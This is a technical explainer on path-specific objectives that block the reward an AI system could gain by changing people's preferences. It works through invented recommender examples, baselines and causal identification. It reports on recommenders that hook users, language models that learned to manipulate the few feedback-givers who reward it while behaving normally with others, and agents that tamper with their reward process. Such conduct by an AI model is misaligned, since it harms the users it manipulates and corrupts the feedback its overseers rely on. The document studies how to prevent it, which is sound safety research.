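# Estimating rewards with human influence blocked, from logged interaction data

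## What a path-blocked objective asks of the logs

A path-blocked objective scores an AI system's actions by the reward they earn, leaving out any reward that came from changing the preferences, beliefs or mood of the people it deals with. It matters most for systems that learn from human reactions, such as content recommenders that learn from clicks and chatbots that learn from thumbs-up ratings. A reward without this influence never occurs, so it has to be estimated from logs of what did occur. That is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under other circumstances.

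The objective responds to the worry that a system rewarded for human reactions can often get more reward by changing the human. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how they judge the system's actions, which those actions can change. In their toy example, a recommender can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob, who rates it at -100 at first and at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward therefore converts him. They argue that recommenders that maximise cumulative engagement have roughly this structure, because each click depends on the user's cognitive state at that moment.

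Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

### Policies, rewards and a running example

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes, possibly at random. For a recommender, the observation, or context, is a user and the circumstances of the visit, the action is the item it shows, and the reward is a number such as 1 for a click. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on a streaming platform. One policy, the logging policy, serves recommendations for a while, and the platform records each context,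 action and reward. Engineers then want to know the value of another policy, the candidate policy, before they try it on live users. A policy's value is its average reward. They can't just replay the candidate policy over the logged data, because the reward is known only for the actions that the logging policy took (*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, 2026).

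As a running example, a small invented recommender shows a visitor either balanced content or bait. The visitor becomes calm or hooked, and then clicks or doesn't. A click gives a reward of 1.

| Content shown | Chance of becoming hooked | Click rate if calm | Click rate if hooked | Ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Bait | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The ordinary values are weighted averages, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 for balanced content and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72 for bait. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore show bait, even though calm users click on it less than on balanced content. Bait has the higher value only because it hooks more people, and hooked people click on it 90% of the time.

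### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

Averages in a log are a poor guide to what an action would do. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) give an example from Bing's search advertising system in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. They asked whether the second ad on a page gets more clicks when the first ad is strong. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the system rated the first ad highly, against 6.2% of the other pages. But when they split the pages by the system's rating of the second ad, the second ad got clicked less often below a highly rated first ad in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The most likely explanation is that people who intend to buy something click on ads in every position, and the system's ratings also reflect that intention.

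Causal notation distinguishes what tends to accompany bait from what bait would cause. A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the running example, the arrows go from content to state, from content to click, and from state to click. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention, written with the do-operator as do(*A* = bait), replaces the function for the content *A* with the constant "bait" and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. If *Z* is the user's state, $Z_{\text{bait}}$ is the state this user would have under that intervention.

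The same notation can describe a mixture of two interventions. Writing *R* for the click, the expression

$$R_{\text{bait},\,Z_{\text{balanced}}}$$

is the click of a user who sees bait but whose state is the one balanced content would have produced. To compute it in a model, run the functions once with balanced content and keep the resulting state. Then run them again with the same noise and with bait, and insert the saved state where the new one would have gone. This is a nested counterfactual. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain it on almost the same set-up, with posts, a user's opinion and clicks.

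### The control incentive and the delicate state

Everitt and colleagues needed nested counterfactuals to define when a system stands to gain from influencing a variable *X*. Their definition compares two expectations of total reward $\mathcal{U}$ under an optimal policy, both conditional on what the system observed. The first, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}]$, is the expected reward when the system follows the policy. The second, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}]$, is the expected reward when *X* is set to the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision *d*, while everything else still follows the decision it really made. If the two differ for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*, or a control incentive for short.

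They also proved a test that needs only the graph. A graph allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Content → state → click is such a path. They acknowledge that the test identifies where an incentive can exist but doesn't measure its strength. It has still been useful. *MONA* (2025), for example, applies it to a training method that optimises one step at a time, and proves that the resulting agent has no control incentive on later states.

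Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed to remove the incentive by cutting the path inside the objective. They divide the state of the world into delicate state and robust state. Delicate state is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write down a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify, because there may be no defensible ranking of them, or designers may not trust themselves to write one. In other cases the difficulty is legal (a trading system that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation) or practical, as when the delicate part is the machinery that computes the reward and a tampered version would no longer penalize tampering. Robust state is everything else, and the system may influence it in pursuit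 of reward. In their recommender experiment, users' preferences are delicate and users' loyalty to the platform is robust, on the view that winning loyalty through good service is fine.

The path-specific objective scores an action *a* against a default action $\bar a$. First fix a policy $\pi$ for the steps that follow. Next work out how the delicate state would develop if the system took $\bar a$ now. Then compute the total reward from taking *a*, with that delicate state substituted for the real one at every later step:

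$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Strictly, the objective is this quantity minus the expected reward under the default action, but the subtracted term is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't change the ranking. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) gives the general method for following an effect along some paths and not others.

In the graph, the substitution deletes the arrows to the delicate state from present and future actions and from the robust state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, the system could still influence the delicate state indirectly, for example by getting the person to visit more often so that the extra visits change their tastes. With both sets of arrows gone, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the graph test shows no control incentive on the delicate state.

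Blocking the path removes the arrows only from the calculation. In the world, the system's actions still affect people as a side effect. Whether this is harmless depends on stability, a property discussed later with the recommender experiment. The choice of default is also a substantial question, which the next section covers.

### Barging, and a game with nothing left to learn

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works but gives a reward of only 1, since the ice cream is mostly gone when the agent arrives. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by pushing them into the river. This opens the short path but gives no reward in itself.

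An ordinary reward-maximising agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. To show what is wrong with this, the paper adds a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the agent -1. The path-blocked objective computes every plan's reward with the person still on the path. Barging then gains nothing and the short path gives zero reward, so the path-blocked agent takes the long path and gets 1 on both measures. The method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty into the reward, as a designer could in this simple example. In those cases, the corrected return wouldn't be available even as a check.

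The agent still responds to where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path, because the person is already in the water. Its average return rises to 1.43, while its corrected return falls to 0.9. The objective therefore removes the reward for changing the delicate state but still lets the system respond to it.

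The method has a drawback, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) found using two toy games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In one, an agent that is either weak or strong can bluff an attacker by defending its position even when weak. Cutting the path through the attacker's decision produced an honest agent that did as well as any honest agent could. In the other, the agent knows a number, a second player bets on it, and the agent is rewarded only through its influence on that bet. With that path cut, every policy scored the same, so the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. A path-blocked objective doesn't distinguish between deceiving people and informing them, so it gives no training signal to a system whose whole job is to change someone's mind.

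### The value that no row contains

Back to the recommender, with balanced content as the default action. Bait's path-blocked value combines the click rates for bait with the states that follow balanced content:

$$\sum_z \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{bait}, z]\,P(z \mid \text{balanced}) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

Balanced content keeps its 0.52 because its own state is the default one. Bait drops from 0.72 to 0.42, so it now ranks below balanced content. The 0.30 it lost is exactly the part of its score that came from hooking people.

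A path-blocked objective does not forbid hooking people. Suppose calm users clicked on bait at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Its path-blocked value would be 0.66, the recommender would show it, and 70% of users would end up hooked as before. Other proposals do limit the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would allow a policy only if people's preferences under it stay within a set distance of their preferences under a reference policy. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say that such impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". They add that a penalty on change creates an incentive to stop people from developing new interests.

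Suppose a company has a large log from this recommender that even records who was calm and who was hooked, though psychological states are hard to record. Each row contains the visitor's state only after the content that visitor saw, and rows for balanced content contain no click on bait. The path-blocked value needs a visitor's click on bait together with the same visitor's state after balanced content. Of every 100 people who saw bait, about 70 became hooked. Balanced content would have hooked about 20 of the 100, so at least 50 of those 70 would otherwise have been calm. The log doesn't show which ones, or whether they would have clicked.

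Neither more data of the same kind nor a randomised trial of bait against balanced content would help. The trial could estimate the 0.72 and 0.52 to any precision, but no visitor in it would be in the mixed condition. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients on it take more aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To learn how well the drug would work if each patient took the same amount of aspirin as they would untreated, one would have to observe the same patients with and without treatment. That is rarely feasible, and a patient who has already been treated can't then be observed as an untreated one.

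The formula above gets 0.42 by treating people who stayed calm after bait as stand-ins for people who would have been calm after balanced content, and likewise for people who got hooked. The click rates can then come from the log's bait rows, and the frequency of each state from its balanced rows. If the people whom bait fails to hook are unusual in some way that also affects their clicking, they are poor stand-ins and the answer is wrong. The problem is worse over several steps, where, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments alone cannot determine the effect and further assumptions are needed.

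Under suitable assumptions, there are three main ways to compute the estimate. Importance sampling keeps the logged rewards and reweights the rows, so that calm visitors who saw bait count for more and hooked ones for less. Doubly robust estimators combine weights with fitted models of how people respond. In ordinary policy evaluation, according to *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025), this combination reduces the variance of the weighted estimate while keeping it unbiased. A structural simulator models the functions and the noise, so an analyst can run the same simulated visitor twice, carry the state over from one run to the other, and read off the click. Farquhar and colleagues computed their objective in simulated environments whose rules were known from the start.

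## Choosing which human state to assume

The value of 0.42 for bait was calculated with balanced content as the default action, which meant treating 20% of visitors as hooked. A different default gives a different value, and we can't use logged data to determine which default is right, because each corresponds to a different question. An analyst therefore has to choose the baseline state, the value of the delicate state that replaces the real one, before estimating anything.

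In the running example, the choice comes down to one number, the probability *p* that the visitor is hooked in the baseline. The path-blocked values are

$$\text{balanced: } 0.5(1-p) + 0.6p = 0.5 + 0.1p$$
$$\text{bait: } 0.3(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

Bait's value rises faster with *p* because being hooked triples its click rate. The two values are equal when 0.5 + 0.1*p* = 0.3 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4. Above that threshold, showing bait maximizes the objective, even though the objective gives no credit for hooking anyone.

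| Baseline | *p* | Balanced | Bait | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at calm | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Balanced |
| Default policy: always balanced | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | Balanced |
| Default policy: either at random | 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.57 | Bait |
| Default policy: always bait | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.72 | Bait |
| Fixed at hooked | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Bait |

### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues list three ways to set the baseline. The robust and delicate states when the system acts are $s_t$ and $z_t$, and the baseline state *n* steps later is $\bar z$.

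The simplest choice is a fixed state, $\bar z = z_t$. It requires only measuring the person's state before the action, and it works if that state would have changed little without the system's influence. Over longer periods, it judges rewards by tastes the person would have outgrown. The measured state also includes the effects of any earlier influence. For example, a visitor who arrives hooked gets bait, at 0.90 against 0.60, even if last month's version of the same recommender hooked them.

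A state baseline uses a rule for how the state drifts:

$$\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". The analyst has to know how the state tends to change by itself, perhaps from surveys of people who don't use the platform. Small errors in the assumed rule for this change add up over time. Suppose the rule is that 10% of calm people become hooked at each visit, whatever they see, and nobody recovers. Someone who starts calm then has *p* = 0.34 after four visits and 0.41 after five, so the objective switches to bait at the fifth visit. If the rate were 5%, it would switch at the tenth.

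The third kind, a policy baseline, uses the state that a default policy $\bar\pi$ would have produced:

$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$$

Computing this means following the default policy for *n* steps and, for each outcome, adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions and states that lead to it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this option the most principled of the three, but it requires a simulation of the whole system that is accurate enough to show how people would have developed. For a single step, logs that contain the default policy's actions may be enough.

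A policy baseline misleads when the simulation is wrong or the default policy is poor. If the default shows bait with probability *q*, then *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, and bait scores higher than the other kind of content whenever *q* is above 0.4. This includes a default that shows the two kinds with equal probability. If the platform's existing policy maximises clicks, it always shows bait, so using it as the default restores bait's full ordinary value of 0.72. That policy is still a tempting default because the logs contain so much data from it.

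The choice doesn't always matter this much. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three kinds in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The fixed state was the users' initial preferences, the drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the default policy picked topics at random. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the default policy did marginally better than the other two. Preferences in that simulation move slowly, which probably kept the three baselines close together. In the running example, the baselines are far apart and the threshold lies between them.

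### Keeping the action out of the baseline

Whichever kind the analyst picks, the baseline state must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If the baseline for bait came from people who had just seen bait, *p* would be 0.7 for bait and 0.2 for balanced content, and the analyst would be estimating the ordinary objective again. Indirect dependence is harder to notice. For example, a drift rule that uses the number of later visits violates the requirement if bait affects how often people return. A contaminated baseline can restore the incentive to manipulate, as a later section explains.

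As Farquhar and colleagues point out, several earlier safety proposals amount to choosing a baseline. For example, the frozen preference model of Everitt and colleagues uses a fixed-state baseline, because it rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

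Other proposals deal with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. The delicate state is then the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a design with a policy baseline, in which the agent works out which reward function people would have implemented if it had followed a safe policy, and then optimises that function. The paper compares this counterfactual design with agents that use a fixed-state baseline, judging the future by their current reward function. The counterfactual design can anticipate changes in what people want, but it can require a lot of computation.

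*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) generalises the idea to any process for learning a reward function. The agent cannot influence the result if it uses the reward function it would have learned from that process under some fixed policy. The paper's simplest example is an instruction to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago.

Decoupled approval, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), is a less obvious case. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples separately, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't receive the corrupted score. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a policy baseline whose default action is freshly sampled from the agent's own current policy.

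However, the usual guarantees that learning will converge don't apply if the default changes with the policy, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the default to be independent of the current policy. In the running example, suppose the recommender uses its current policy as the default and gradually shifts towards whichever content scores higher. If it starts by showing bait less than 40% of the time, it moves towards balanced content. If it starts above 40%, it moves towards bait, and each step raises *p* and increases bait's scoring advantage.

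### Natural preference shifts

A uniformly random policy is a popular default because it appears to have no agenda. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use the term "natural preference shifts" for the way people's preferences would move under a random recommender. What they have in mind is a user who can see and process all the available content and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a user. Random recommendations are their substitute, since these at least remove the recommender's own agency. (How well a model trained on logs can predict these shifts is a question for the section on simulated users.)

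The name is somewhat misleading, because a random recommender still shows people a small selection that reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If 70% of the items in the running example were bait, a random pick would give *p* = 0.55, and bait would win comfortably. Catalogues fill up with whatever earned clicks in the past, so a random default can carry over the influence of earlier recommenders. In the 2022 simulation, preferences also drifted from their starting point under random recommendations, in the opposite direction to the one favoured by the engagement-maximising systems.

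Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content also have difficulty finding a neutral comparison. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), the most common choice is probably a reverse chronological feed, while other studies have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

The 2022 paper claims less for its baseline than the name implies. It treats natural shifts as one example of "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful, and penalises policies for moving people far from them. It uses initial preferences as a second example, which it calls "very crude". The paper accepts that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies, which is reasonable for a warning system. A path-blocked objective depends much more on its baseline, because the baseline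 person's reactions determine the whole score.

### Eight objectives for people who change

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice of this kind can work in general. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and a single reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, gives each of a person's cognitive states $\theta$ its own reward function $R_\theta$. An objective therefore has to specify which cognitive state's judgement counts, and they compare eight ways of doing this.

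| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can still favour harmful influence |
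| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the policy leaves their natural development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Still permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

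The real-time objective is the ordinary one, and the initial objective is a fixed-state baseline. Carroll and colleagues place the objective of Farquhar and colleagues under natural shifts. It maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. This is a policy baseline with inaction as the default.

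In one of their examples of how the natural-shifts objective fails, clickbait gets a good reaction at first but leaves users disillusioned, after which they give lower rewards. The user never becomes disillusioned in the baseline, so a system maximizing this objective serves clickbait every time. Blocking the path through a person's state excludes the harm done along that path as well as the gain. The ordinary objective includes the later loss, so a system maximizing it over a long enough horizon would serve clickbait only at the last step.

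In another example, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Without the system, he would still want to be a poet, so his baseline self approves of every push towards poetry. The system therefore turns him into an unhappy poet.

The constrained and ParetoUD objectives avoid both failures, but mostly by holding the recommender to the default policy. In the running example, a constraint to leave people's development unchanged would allow only policies that hook as many people as the default does. With balanced content as the default, the recommender could never show bait, and with the coin-toss default, it would have to show bait exactly half the time.

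Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. They argue from counterexamples, which leaves open whether a ninth objective could do better, but another argument in the paper makes that less likely. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once energised she is glad of the nudges. Bob is turned into a conspiracy theorist by a recommender. Apart from the names, the two cases have exactly the same states, actions and rewards. Many people would approve of the influence on Diana and object to the influence on Bob. A formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't match those people's judgments of both.

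Defenders of a baseline can partly answer the clickbait example. Farquhar and colleagues let the designer choose which parts of a person's state to block, while the 2024 paper applies each objective to the whole cognitive state. A designer could treat trust in the recommender as robust state, as Farquhar and colleagues do with loyalty in their simulation, and the damage from clickbait would count again. But the system would then have an incentive to win trust by any means that works.

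The two papers also mean different things by an incentive to influence. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective has this incentive if every optimal policy changes how people develop, even as a side effect. A path-blocked objective does not prevent side effects, but its defenders can argue that these are usually milder than deliberate manipulation. This argument relies on the delicate state being stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it.

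Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences are plausibly stable, because they already withstand competing pressures. But their simulated recommender is not stable, since even random recommendations changed users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite this result against Farquhar and colleagues. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem, although one example is enough to show that it is unstable.

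## Checking whether the logs can answer the question

Fixing the baseline turns the path-blocked value into a definite number, but the logs may still not determine it. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the logged data, together with stated causal assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. If the path-blocked value isn't identified, two populations can produce the same distribution of logs but have different path-blocked values, so collecting more logs can't show which value is correct.

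### A single step

The calculation that gave 0.42 for bait extends easily to logs that record some context *W*, such as whether the visitor is new. With *a* for the candidate action and $\bar a$ for the default action, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}]=\sum_w P(w)\sum_z \mathbb{E}[R\mid a,z,w]\;P(z\mid \bar a,w)$$

Within each context, the estimator takes the average reward of people who got *a* and ended up in state *z*, and weights it by how often *z* follows the default action. It then averages the results over contexts. For a personalised policy, *a* is the action the policy would choose in context *w*. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) uses this version to estimate which HIV drug would work best if patients took their pills as reliably as they would on an easier reference drug.

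No row of the log contains the quantity on the left, but the right side uses only averages from the log. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) lists the assumptions that make the two sides equal. These assumptions fall into four groups.

| Assumption | Meaning for a user log | Does randomising the content guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | People logged as "saw bait, stayed calm" clicked as they would have if someone had set both by hand | No |
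| No unrecorded common causes | Within a context, nothing missing from the log affects any two of content, state and click | Only for the pairs that include content |
| Support | Every state that follows balanced content also occurs among people who saw bait | No, although it does put both kinds of content in every context |
| Cross-world independence | Within a context, the state a person would have after balanced content is unrelated to how they would click on bait in any given state | No |

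Consistency depends on how well the log measures the state. If "calm" is one answer in a survey, it may cover both contented and bored people. Balanced content might leave people contented while bait leaves them bored. The click rate of calm people who saw bait would then describe bored people only, so it would be the wrong number to use in the estimate.

A later section covers unrecorded common causes. Randomising both the content and the state would rule them out, but as Miles points out, it would also hide how the content affects the state, which the formula needs.

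Cross-world independence concerns two things that nobody can observe in the same person, so experimenters can't enforce it or refute it with data. In the running example, suppose the other three assumptions hold. Then of every 100 visitors, 30 would click on bait if calm and 90 would if hooked. After balanced content, 80 of the 100 would be calm and 20 hooked. The log doesn't show how these groups overlap. Among the 80, anywhere from 10 to 30 would click on bait while calm, and among the 20, anywhere from 10 to 20 would click while hooked. Bait's path-blocked value therefore lies somewhere between 0.20 and 0.50. Under cross-world independence it is 0.42, because 30% of the 80 (24 visitors) would click while calm and 90% of the 20 (18 visitors) would click while hooked.

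Balanced content scores 0.52, which is higher than any value in bait's range, so the ranking doesn't depend on the untestable assumption. The range won't always settle the ranking, but it is worth computing before relying on a single number. Farquhar and colleagues also mention bounds as an option, and add that in a simulated environment one can simply assume the independence.

Cross-world independence can fail when the action changes something that then affects both the state and the reward. For example, an HIV drug can have toxic effects, which may affect the patient's health directly and also make the patient less willing to take the pills. Neither recording toxicity nor randomising the drug solves the problem. Over several steps, almost any recommender has a variable like this.

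### A variable that needs two values

Suppose the recommender's reward is the number of notifications a visitor clicks during the following week. The first item shown affects whether the visitor turns notifications on. The designers count the notification setting as robust state because they are happy for the recommender to win subscribers, but a week of notifications is also habit-forming.

```
content ──► notifications ─────────────► clicks
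                  │                        ▲
                  └───► calm or hooked ────┘
```

The objective permits the upper path and blocks the lower one. To score bait, we need the visitor's notification setting after bait for the upper path, and the same visitor's setting after balanced content for the lower path. Writing *S* for the setting, the quantity we want is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\big(S_{\text{bait}},\;Z(S_{\text{balanced}})\big)\big]$$

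in which *S* appears twice with different values. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl named such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness in court who changes their testimony. Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, restate the criterion. A variable is a recanting witness if some of the paths that start with the arrow from the action to that variable are permitted and others are blocked. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) puts the requirement in terms of arrows: each arrow out of the action can carry only one value of the action.

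If there is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is generally not identified. According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), this is so even in models where every variable has its own independent noise. Farquhar and colleagues apply the criterion to their own objective and find a witness, the robust state one step after the action. (Their sentence stating the criterion contains an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, but the example shows what they intended.)

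For example, suppose 60% of visitors turn notifications on after seeing bait and 40% do after seeing balanced content. Of these subscribers, 80% are hooked by the time clicks are counted, compared with 20% of non-subscribers. Hooked subscribers click on 10 notifications each, calm subscribers on 5, and non-subscribers on none. Subscribers therefore average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 clicks, so the ordinary values are 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for bait and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for balanced content.

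Two different populations could both fit these figures. In the first, everyone who would subscribe after balanced content would also subscribe after bait. Out of 100 people, 60 subscribe after bait, and 40 of them would also have subscribed after balanced content. Those 40 keep a subscriber's baseline state and average 9 clicks. The other 20 get the baseline state of someone without notifications, so only 20% of them count as hooked and they average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 clicks. Bait's path-blocked value is (40 × 9 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 4.8.

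In the second population, bait and balanced content appeal to entirely different people. None of bait's 60 subscribers would have subscribed after balanced content, so they average 6 clicks and the value is 3.6. Bait therefore only ties with balanced content here, although it beats it in the first population. Both populations produce the same logs and the same results in a randomised trial.

The overlap matters here because being hooked adds clicks only for subscribers. If it added the same number for everyone, we could average the effects of the setting and of the state separately, and we would get the same answer for both populations.

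### Cutting only the direct arrows

Nabi and colleagues avoid the recanting witness by choosing a target that blocks fewer paths of influence. Their work covers any number of decision stages, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as limited to a single time step. At each stage, a doctor chooses a drug, the patient adheres to it more or less well, and the clinic measures the patient's health. The target uses the reference drug only along the direct arrows from drug to adherence, and the candidate policy's choice along every other arrow. Later adherence can therefore still respond to the patient's health under the candidate policy.

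Each variable now has a single value, so no witness recants. For two steps, with delicate states $Z_1, Z_2$, a robust state $S_1$ between them, and context *W*, the formula is

$$\sum_{w,z_1,s_1,z_2} P(w)\,P(z_1\mid w,\bar a_1)\,P(s_1\mid w,a_1,z_1)\,P(z_2\mid w,\bar a_1,\bar a_2,z_1,s_1)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid w,a_1,a_2,z_1,s_1,z_2]$$

The default actions $\bar a_1,\bar a_2$ appear only in the factors for the delicate state. But the factor for $z_2$ also contains $s_1$, and $s_1$ depends on the candidate action $a_1$.

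*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) notes that interventions on arrows out of the action are always identified if the log records every variable and the noise terms are independent. The paper also gives a graph with hidden variables where the value of a fixed action is identified but the value of a policy that adapts to context is not. A personalised recommender therefore needs its own check, even if the logs are sufficient to evaluate each item by itself.

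Nabi and colleagues computed their target from the records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria. Their best policy with adherence and toxicity held at reference levels had an expected log CD4 count (a measure of immune health) of 6.89 (95% interval 5.76 to 7.10), compared with 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) for the best ordinary policy. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the example is better evidence that the calculation is feasible than that the policy is beneficial.

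For a recommender, the problem is the arrow from $s_1$ to $z_2$. In the notifications example, content affects the state only through notifications, so there is no direct arrow to cut. Bait keeps its full ordinary value of 5.4, including the clicks it gained by hooking people. Because the control incentive remains, Farquhar and colleagues also remove the arrows from the robust state. In medicine, the smaller cut may be what the doctor wants, because when patients feel better and then change how they take their pills, that change is arguably part of how the drug works. The smaller cut is much harder to defend when the goal is to stop a system from gaining reward by changing people.

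A designer could also reclassify the witness as delicate. Nabi and colleagues did something like this when they fixed toxicity along with adherence. Reclassifying notifications blocks every path through them, and the value is identified again. But bait then scores 3.6, the same as balanced content, and the recommender gets no credit for winning subscribers, which the designers wanted to reward.

### Drawing the delicate state at random

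The other solution keeps all the arrows cut but changes the state we insert. Instead of the state this particular visitor would have had, we use an interventional draw, which is a random draw from the distribution of states that the default policy produces among people with the same recorded context. Over several steps, we draw a whole trajectory of delicate states at once, because drawing each step separately would produce trajectories that switch between calm and hooked far more often than real ones do.

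Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022), in *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*, prove that the resulting value is identified without cross-world independence. They need only support and no unrecorded common causes. Their result is for fixed sequences of actions, but it adapts to policies. Assume that the next robust state and the next delicate state are independent of each other once we know the current state and action. Starting from a known state $(s_0,z_0)$, first compute how likely each delicate trajectory is under the default policy $\bar\pi$:

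$$q(z_{1:T})=\sum_{s,a}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_t,a_t)\,P(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_t,a_t)$$

Then compute the total reward of the candidate policy $\pi$ with that trajectory held in place:

$$v(z_{1:T})=\sum_{s,a}\;\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_t,a_t)\Big]\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the expected reward at step *t* given the action and the states before and after it. The path-blocked value is

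$$\sum_{z_{1:T}} q(z_{1:T})\,v(z_{1:T})$$

The second expression has no factor for how the delicate state changes, because its trajectory is already given. The independence assumption lets us write the factor $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_t,a_t)$ in that expression without also conditioning on $z_{t+1}$. If notifications and mood changed together within a step, we would first have to work out which caused the other.

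In the notifications example, the default leaves 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of people hooked. Bait earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 with the state fixed at hooked, and 0.6 × 5 = 3 with it fixed at calm. The value is 0.44 × 6 + 0.56 × 3 = 4.32 in both populations, so it no longer depends on who would have subscribed to what.

The random draw also changes the value of balanced content, from 3.6 to 0.4 × (0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 5) = 2.88, because it removes the correlation between having notifications and being hooked by them. New content that worked exactly like balanced content would also score 2.88, and would look much worse than the default if the analyst compared it with 3.6. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to use draws for every action, including the default.

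The number of trajectories to sum over also grows quickly, and two states and ten steps already give 1,024. The method of Díaz and colleagues works only for delicate states that fall into categories. The estimators described later avoid some of this computation, but a finely graded measure of mood would still require a lot of it.

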